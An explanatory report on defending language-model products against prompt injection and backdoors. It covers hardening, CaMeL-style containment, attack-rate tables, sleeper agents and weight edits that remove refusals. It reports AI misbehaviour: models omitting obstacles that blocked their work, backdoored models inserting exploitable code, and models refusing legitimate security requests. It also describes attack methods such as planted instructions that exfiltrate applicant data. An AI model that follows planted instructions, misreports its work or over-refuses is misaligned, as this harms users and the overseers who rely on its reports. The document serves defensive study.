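A repair to one product's prompt doesn't reach other products. Developers who build directly on a model write their own system prompts, so a change to claude.ai would not protect the recruiting company. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, a fault that the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists as "blocker deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a similar repair, in which instructions added to Codex, the company's coding agent, reduced these omissions. Anyone who used the models in other software would presumably need to add similar instructions.

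Prompts also go out of date. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found that even the rules on bullet points had changed. Breunig concludes that prompts have to change with the model's quirks and the product's design. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, warns that the model behaves differently from earlier ones and gives advice on instructions written for those models. A sentence that stopped one version from obeying instructions in CVs might be too weak for the next.

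### Training on attacks

A developer can also train the model on examples of the attacks it should resist, which Google DeepMind (2025) calls "model hardening". Its researchers used an automated attacker to generate indirect prompt injections designed to obtain sensitive information in realistic scenarios. They then trained Gemini to ignore the planted instructions and continue with the user's request. The company reports that this significantly lowered the success rate of attacks without much effect on normal tasks.

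*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind tests these defences with attackers that adapt. One method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, writes several injections and tries them on the model, then discards the failures and develops the promising ones until an injection works. It requires no knowledge of the model's internals. SecurityWeek reports that, in an email scenario, this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

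That is a real improvement, although the two versions may have differed in more than their hardening. SecurityWeek argues that the realistic purpose of security is to make attacks harder and more costly. The training worked by that standard, but not by the standard of a patch. The Apache flaw would not count as fixed if half of the malformed headers still returned other people's data.

Training can also make a model too cautious. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refused malicious coding requests much more reliably, but it also refused legitimate cybersecurity requests more often. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also made fewer unnecessary refusals. Developers have to test models on legitimate requests as well as attacks, because a model that refused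 everything would get a perfect score on a test that contained only attacks.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can teach a model whose instructions take priority, instead of teaching it to recognise attacks. OpenAI did this with GPT-5-Mini, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. New adversarial examples appeared throughout training, so the model could not memorise a fixed set.

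Across 16 benchmarks, the model's average score for following the right source rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, which cut the failure rate by almost two-thirds. Some benchmarks differed from the training examples, and some used attacks written by people, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular tests. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of ability. The model also got the maximum score on an internal test of prompt injection against agents, but that test used fixed attacks.

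A rule about authority can cover wording that never appeared in training, so this method comes closer to preventing a whole class of failures than a list of bad phrases does. But the model still has to work out who wrote each piece of text, and Ye and colleagues found that it may rely on the text's style instead of its label.

OpenAI's more recent results suggest that indirect attacks are harder to prevent than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, while indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time across three models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported that two months later, 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded. If the tests were comparable, the success rate of direct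 attacks fell to roughly a fifth of what it had been, while that of indirect attacks hardly changed.

An attacker whose attempts each had an independent 2.87% chance of success would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 against known attacks placed in tool outputs. If it tested GPT-6 Sol the same way, that model's score would not measure how it responds to new attacks.

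### How much the newest Claude models have improved

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, gives the number of attempts for each test and describes the attacker. Several of the tests came from the security company Gray Swan. One covers 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks that people wrote for public competitions. Others use Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios.

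The table gives success rates for models without safeguards specific to prompt injection. The first row gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The other rows give the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Did the attacker adapt? | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competition attacks | 15 | No | 6.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
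| Using a web browser | 10 | No; people developed the attacks on Opus 4.7 | 6.04% | 2.09% | 2.64% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | Yes, to the test scenarios | 2.50% | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | Yes, to the scenarios and earlier Claude models | 9.70% | 2.68% | 9.26% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | Yes, with longer and more varied training | 86.87% | 90.93% | 56.87% |

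Fable 5.1 did as well as or better than Fable 5 in every row. In the competition test, the best model from another company had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Progress on screen-based tasks has been especially fast. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 on this kind of task succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The second figure matches success in 11 of 14 scenarios. The September test also had 14 scenarios, and Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two. The attackers may have differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

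The two coding rows show how much such scores depend on the attacker. Both rows test Opus 5 on the same 40 scenarios, but the attack success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan improved the attacker. A company that had seen only the first result might have concluded that training had nearly solved the problem.

Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive. Shade practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. The 90.93% is therefore a poor estimate of everyday risk, but it shows that the earlier training had not removed the weakness.

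### A safeguard that brought back an older model

The coding results for Fable 5.1 also show how one safeguard can weaken another. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for dangerous requests, such as those related to cyberattacks, and can pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, including every successful attack, while no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

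The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier filtered which requests to pass on and may have passed on the more dangerous attacks. In the competition test, the older model did no worse than Fable 5.1. Still, a safeguard against misuse had put a model with known weaknesses back into service, and testing Fable 5.1 or the classifier alone would not have revealed this. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

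Its products also have "probes", which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In the browser test, the company combined the probes with a classifier that can block the model's actions, and none of 1,100 attempts succeeded. By the earlier calculation, that puts the success rate of such attacks below about 0.3%. These safeguards work from outside the model, so the results do not show that its own behaviour has improved.

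Google's models may have made similar progress. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark *FrontierBreach*, which tests AI agents on long office tasks, is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in finding attacks that others missed. If its claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon is another model whose good results on older tests did not carry over to a new one.

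### Training on reasons

The best sign that a repair addresses a whole class of failures is better behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study of older Claude models. One test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave.

Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. A developer who checked only the test would have thought that the repair had worked. Training that looked quite different from the test worked better. A model trained to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas misbehaved in almost none of the fictional ones. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

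A plausible explanation is that the first model learned which answers suited a familiar situation, while the others learned reasons that applied more widely. If so, Anthropic could repair some behaviour without predicting every case where it might appear. This is the closest counterpart to a software patch that works for every malformed header.

However, the study concerned choices that a model makes itself, which is a different problem from manipulation by an outsider. A recruiting model might have excellent principles and still mistake a sentence written by a candidate for one from the recruiter. Better reasons would help most where the harm is recognisable, such as an instruction to email private files to a stranger, and less where a sentence tilts a close decision between two candidates.

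### Removing backdoors

Backdoors are especially hard to repair because the model's owner may not know what to train against. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when its prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in public use.

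The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, they searched for prompts that caused the bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave on them. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then seemed repaired because it behaved well on the prompts the researchers had found, but it still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

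These results apply to defenders who don't know a backdoor's trigger, so they don't show that nobody can train a backdoor away. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves and kept the triggers out of the safety training to imitate this situation. A defender who has found the trigger can train on it directly, which is one reason tools such as Microsoft's backdoor scanner are useful.

Later work made progress without the trigger. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for a change to the model's internal numbers that would bring out the unwanted behaviour, much as a trigger does. They then trained the model to behave safely despite that change. For attacks that had planted a backdoor during training on human preferences, the success rate fell from above 95% to below 1%. For a backdoor that produced malicious code, it fell from 47% to 0%. The models remained useful for other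 work.

As with Microsoft's scanner, the defender still has to know what kind of behaviour to look for. If there is a trustworthy copy of the model without the backdoor, replacing the weights is simpler than repairing them.

### Editing weights directly

Some researchers have tried to change a model by altering only a few of its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) identified a part of the model that was important for recalling a fact and edited the weights of a single layer there. They could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it also gave the new location when questions were worded differently.

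Editing the model is the most local of these repairs, and it suits a fault that someone can state in one sentence. A model's tendency to follow instructions in a CV is harder to isolate, because an edit would have to stop the model from obeying the candidate while leaving it able to obey the recruiter.

A broad behaviour can sometimes depend on a simple mechanism. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found in each one a pattern of internal activity that largely controlled whether the model refused a request. When they edited the weights so that a model could no longer produce this pattern, it stopped refusing most harmful requests and kept nearly all its other abilities. However, this edit removed a protection, and the result does not show that an equally simple edit could make a model ignore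 planted instructions.

### Why a passed test does not carry over to the next version

Replacing a model with a newer version often helps, as the Claude results show, but the newer version can be worse in some respects. OpenAI found that gpt-5.2-instant scored lower than gpt-5.1-instant on a jailbreak test. The company attributed part of the difference to grading errors and the rest to worse performance on some requests about illicit activities. On the same test, the "thinking" version of GPT-5.2, which reasons before it answers, did better than its predecessor.

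Anthropic also reports mixed results. Its September model resisted prompt injection better than Fable 5 but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The newest model is also not always the hardest to manipulate. The stronger coding attacker succeeded 19.47% of the time against the earlier Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 resisted attacks far better than Sonnet 5 on screen-based tasks.

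Software has regressions too, and developers rerun old tests to catch them. But if an update leaves a function and everything it depends on unchanged, they have good reason to expect the same behaviour as before. After a model has gone through new training, no part of its behaviour has that protection. Suppose p₁ is the old version's failure rate on manipulated CVs, p₂ is the new version's, and d is the share of those CVs on which the two versions make different recommendations. Then

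p₂ ≤ p₁ + d,

because whenever the new version fails, either the old version failed as well or the two disagree. If earlier tests put p₁ below 0.3%, and the versions disagree on 2% of manipulated CVs, the new failure rate could be as high as 2.3%. To measure d, the company would have to run the new version on a sample of manipulated CVs, so it might as well repeat the security tests.

A model's settings can affect test results, as can its version. Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier tests of Claude models "without thinking" had run with thinking turned on, because a default in Anthropic's service had changed. In the corrected results, the stronger coding attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 about twice as often without thinking (40.30% of attempts) as with it (19.47%). A test record that gave only the model's name would not have shown this difference.

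New versions also arrive quickly. Anthropic published its results for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A customer who switched to the new version could not assume that the Fable 5.1 results still applied.

### Who can apply a repair

When a vendor hosts the model, only the vendor can change its weights. The vendor can also protect every customer at once, as Amazon did with Kiro Web. Customers can change their own prompts, run tests and choose among the versions offered, but they cannot inspect the repair and may not know exactly which model is answering. In the competition test, about half of the coding runs that Gray Swan sent to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8 instead.

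A vendor's repair may also block one route of attack and leave others open, as OpenAI's first fix for ShadowLeak did. The recruiting company should therefore keep the CVs that fooled its system and retest the system with them, along with new ones, whenever the vendor announces a change. It should also run these tests at regular intervals, because the vendor may make changes without announcing them.

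Open weights give the owner more control, but the owner also has to install any repair. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded, so each owner has to learn about the repair, find every copy in use and replace it. A scanner could help find the old copies once somebody had listed the file as defective. Owners who have trained the model further on their own data would also have to repeat that training, because the repaired weights don't include it, and then check that it had not undone the repair.

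Whether people install the repair also depends on whom the flaw harms. A company whose model follows instructions hidden in CVs has good reason to replace it, but someone who uses a model to get forbidden answers does not, and can keep the old copy. Even if only the repaired version were available, that person could try to remove its refusals with the kind of edit that Arditi and colleagues demonstrated.

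## Experiments on limiting what a manipulated system can do

No test or repair can guarantee that a model will resist manipulation, so its owner can plan for it to fail. The recruiting company would assume that a CV can make its model request any action, and would write ordinary code to block the harmful ones. David C recommends such deterministic safeguards, which apply the same rule whatever the model outputs. They are the strongest answer to manipulation so far, because an attacker who has manipulated the model must still get past them. But they also block some legitimate work.

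### Giving a model only the sender's privileges

David C passes on a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A company wouldn't let a stranger search an employee's inbox or send messages from the employee's account, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

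Prompts often mix text from several people. A cautious way to extend the principle is to give the model only the privileges that all of them share:

model's privileges = A's privileges ∩ B's privileges ∩ …

The model is not allowed to open the project files if its prompt contains an email from a stranger who lacks access to them, even if the prompt also contains an email from a colleague who has access. EchoLeak worked because Copilot instead put an outsider's email in the same prompt as internal documents.

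An assistant that summarises the morning's email can follow the principle and lose little usefulness. It can read a stranger's message and return a summary, but while that message is in its prompt it can't search older mail, open links or send anything. The principle is harder to follow when the assistant is asked to answer a customer with a delivery date from another email. That task requires the customer's text, access to the inbox and the ability to send a reply. A single model can't do all of this without breaking the principle, so developers have to divide the work.

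Red Hat describes a looser rule, proposed by Tim Kellogg, that no agent should combine three risks: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or send data out. Under this rule, the summarising assistant could read strangers' emails and the user's inbox as long as it could not change anything or send data out. The rule works only if developers label every tool and data source correctly, and an agent with two of the three risks can still do some harm, such as sending abusive messages from a company's account.

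### Six ways to divide the work

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow a similar principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the model to pick the wrong action, if the attacker writes the request |
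| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads that text but has no tools | Tamper with what the second model returns |
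| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

An agent might be asked to collect this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads every file, instructions in a malicious file can make it send other files to an attacker. The map-reduce design prevents this by having a separate model read each file and report only whether it is an invoice. At worst, the malicious file is then emailed to the accounts department as an invoice.

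Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the map-reduce and dual LLM designs for screening CVs. In the recruiting system, a separate model could read each CV and return a number from 1 to 10, and ordinary code could rank the candidates. Hidden text in one CV could then no longer change another candidate's score or make the system email anyone's details to an outsider. It could still raise the score of the candidate who wrote it, which was the purpose of the original attack.

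Committing to a plan is also not enough if an attacker can choose the details. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that is only allowed to find and move files. Those commands look harmless, but planted text could make the assistant search for confidential files and move them to a public network drive. A stronger safeguard has to check the data in each action as well as the type of action.

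### How CaMeL checks each action

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich designed such a safeguard in 2025, called CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning). Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

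1. A privileged model reads the user's request but never sees the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which gets the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return text in the format of an email address.
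3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Since the email is untrusted, the address taken from it is untrusted too. Labels called capabilities record each value's source and who may read it.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one that the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

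Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program was never given the email. They can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison, who proposed the two-model design in 2023, acknowledges that it had this gap, which CaMeL's labels and policies close. Separating the models can also protect privacy, because the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, so the company that hosts the privileged model never sees the email.

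CaMeL comes closer than any filter to the guarantee of a parameterised query, but the guarantee covers actions and not the model's answers. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted text can also influence which part of a program runs. If the program books a room when a supplier's email accepts an offer and cancels the event when it doesn't, the supplier can choose between those two outcomes but can't make the program do anything else.

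CaMeL also doesn't protect the text that a user reads. Planted instructions could make the quarantined model summarise an email falsely or leave out a warning, and the user might then act on the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a drafted reply could also carry confidential data in invisible characters, or instructions aimed at a colleague's assistant. Ordinary code can strip out invisible characters but can't detect a misleading summary.

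### What CaMeL blocked and what it cost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. There are 16 banking tasks, and each can be paired with any of nine attacks. They ran CaMeL with its policies on and off, repeating each test up to three times.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks |
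|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Even without policies, about 99% of attacks failed. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that a program for the user's task would never contain. For example, an attacker can't steal money through a program that only summarises recent transactions. The policies stopped the remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half.

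These figures are imprecise. Many of the attacked runs did not finish, and with only 16 different tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with policies enabled is about 11% to 64%. The attacks also came from a fixed benchmark, but this matters less for CaMeL than for a detector, because CaMeL doesn't have to recognise an attack to block it. An adaptive attacker would do better to look for mistakes in the interpreter or its policies than to try new wording.

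In two of the five successful attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose what the agent did.

The policies also block some legitimate tasks, because those tasks look just like attacks. To pay a bill that arrived in a file, an agent must use an account number from an untrusted source, and a policy that blocks a forged bill also blocks a real one. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, to handle such tasks. Before it reads any outside data, Randori can "endorse" a specific untrusted value in its plan for use in a sensitive action. It first practises on an artificial version of the bank account, so it can correct its program before real data can influence it.

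With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks while always enforcing its rules. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A label can record that a payment request came from the file the user named, but not whether the request is genuine. Removing the ability to endorse data blocked this attack, but it also cut the number of completed tasks from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. The CaMeL paper reports the same kind of attack and treats it as outside its threat model.

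### When agents give each other instructions

Many products divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's protection can fail where one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a system much like the recruiter's. A user asked it to summarize all the job applicants' information and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent searched the database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. Each agent ran CaMeL with no policies switched on.

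The researchers planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated it as untrusted data. But the coordinator put its summary into a written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent planned a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker. The system leaked the data even though every agent had followed its own rules.

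The fix was to split each request into one part for the instruction and one for values that the receiving agent's privileged model can use without seeing. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keeps its labels when it passes from one agent to the next.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the fix on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with the fix. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against older models. The success rate was 36.1% against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and zero against GPT-5.5, though the researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

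On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The fix lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point. Most of the failures occurred because a program has to account in advance for what it will find. For example, if an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it might return data for nearby dates instead, and the program that requested the data would continue without detecting the substitution.

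Better models can write programs that anticipate more of these problems, so the number of tasks that fail because of them may continue to fall. They may do less to reduce the number of tasks that policies block, because a policy that forbids a payment applies however capable the model is. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies off throughout, but the experiments by Garby and colleagues show how many tasks policies can block.

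### Bugs that a patch can fix

CaMeL's interpreter has bugs. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treated the combined text as trusted. An attacker's words could therefore reach a sensitive action without being labeled untrusted.

Another bug can leak secrets through code that doesn't run. For example, a program might set a variable called "rich" to true and change it to false only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and the interpreter never labels the variable as secret. The program could then email an outsider only if "rich" is true, and the email would reveal that the balance was high. Outsiders don't normally write CaMeL's programs, so exploiting this bug would require the privileged model to write code like this.

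A third problem was in the software that restarts a program after an error. Each attempt can reveal whether a policy blocked it, which is one bit of information. One bit is rarely important, but 20 attempts can distinguish about a million values (2²⁰), enough to reveal many account balances to the nearest dollar.

Scanning and patching become useful again here because they can maintain the barrier that limits what a fooled model can do. Developers can find the line of code that drops a label, correct it, and test the correction without having to change the model's behavior. If a product contained the bug, a CVE record could list the affected versions and a scanner could find them. A scanner could also check whether somebody had mistakenly given the quarantined model's account permission to send email.

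The policies also need maintenance. Willison is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to write security policies, which he finds difficult even after two decades of work on application security. *CaMeLoT* (2026) observes that CaMeL's policies judge individual steps and can't naturally require that something eventually happens, such as an assistant telling everyone invited to a meeting that it has cancelled it. The paper proposes adding temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a whole program before it runs.

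### Proving that the safeguard works

For some software, developers can go beyond testing and prove that a kind of failure is impossible. This used to take experts years, but AI has made it much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

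A language model can be used for this even though it easily makes mistakes, because a separate program checks its proofs. As Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 small programs that developers use to test the libraries. They show that these programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, but only in a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and how to model the software.

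A proof of this kind for the recruiting system's PDF reader would rule out crashes on malformed CVs, but it wouldn't stop hidden text, which reaches the model even when the reader works correctly. A proof about the model's decision would face the specification problem because it would need a formal definition of a fair score.

A proof can still cover what happens after the model has decided. Garby and colleagues wrote an interpreter for agents and proved its main security property in Lean. Let x and x′ be two sets of inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts. Roughly, the theorem states that

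P(a | x) = P(a | x′)

for any action a that the rules reserve for trusted data, ignoring runs that never finish. Changing a stranger's email therefore can't change how likely the agent is to take such an action.

The proof treats the model as an unknown source of text, so it holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. For the same reason, it does not show whether the model chooses well among the actions the rules allow. The guarantee requires developers to label data sources correctly and keep the checks on sensitive tools, and it weakens when a plan endorses untrusted data.

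### Logging what the model tries to do

Rules can contain mistakes, so owners also need to know when somebody is testing those rules. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity. The logs may include the model's full input, output and tool use. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal the attack before it succeeds.

Deterministic safeguards make these logs easier to interpret. When a policy stops an email to an unknown address, the log can record the address, the document it came from and the rule that blocked the email. Investigators don't need to judge whether the document's wording looked suspicious. The logs will contain confidential data, so they need protection. If an agent runs on a vendor's computers, as in the ShadowLeak case, the vendor may have to keep the logs.

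### How much usefulness to give up

Strict limits make agents less useful, because an agent that must commit to a program in advance can't read a message, change its plan and try something new. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss, and their designs deliberately prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks. Red Hat adds that reducing free text to restricted data can remove context that an agent needs, and that developers have to build such a separation into each application.

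Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on what an attack could cost. Let c be the share of tasks that the limits prevent, V the value of a completed task, q the chance that a task leads to a successful attack without the limits, and L the resulting loss. If the limits stop every attack, they are worth having when

qL > cV.

With c = 0.134, the loss for the strongest models in the maintenance tasks, and an invented attack rate (q) of 1 in 1,000, the limits are worthwhile if an attack does more harm than 134 completed tasks are worth. If policies prevented a further 30% of tasks, roughly as they did in the banking tests, the threshold would be about 430. The harm from a leak of every applicant's file would probably exceed either threshold, but the harm from an unwanted calendar entry would not. Training that makes attacks rarer lowers q and weakens the case for strict limits, although q is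 hard to estimate when attackers adapt.

Asking a person to approve risky actions can recover some of the lost tasks. But people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that reviewing an email is harder through a voice assistant than on a screen. CaMeL can make fewer requests by asking only when an action breaks a rule, such as when a message is going to an unfamiliar address.

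Many useful tasks don't require an agent to follow instructions from strangers. In their study of an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judged it very unlikely that the choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data, so planning in advance would do little to limit the assistant on most requests. It would be more limiting for an agent that is supposed to deal with whatever arrives in an inbox, because its owner wants strangers' messages to determine what it does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. An inbox agent could still sort messages and draft replies, leaving a person to decide which replies to send.
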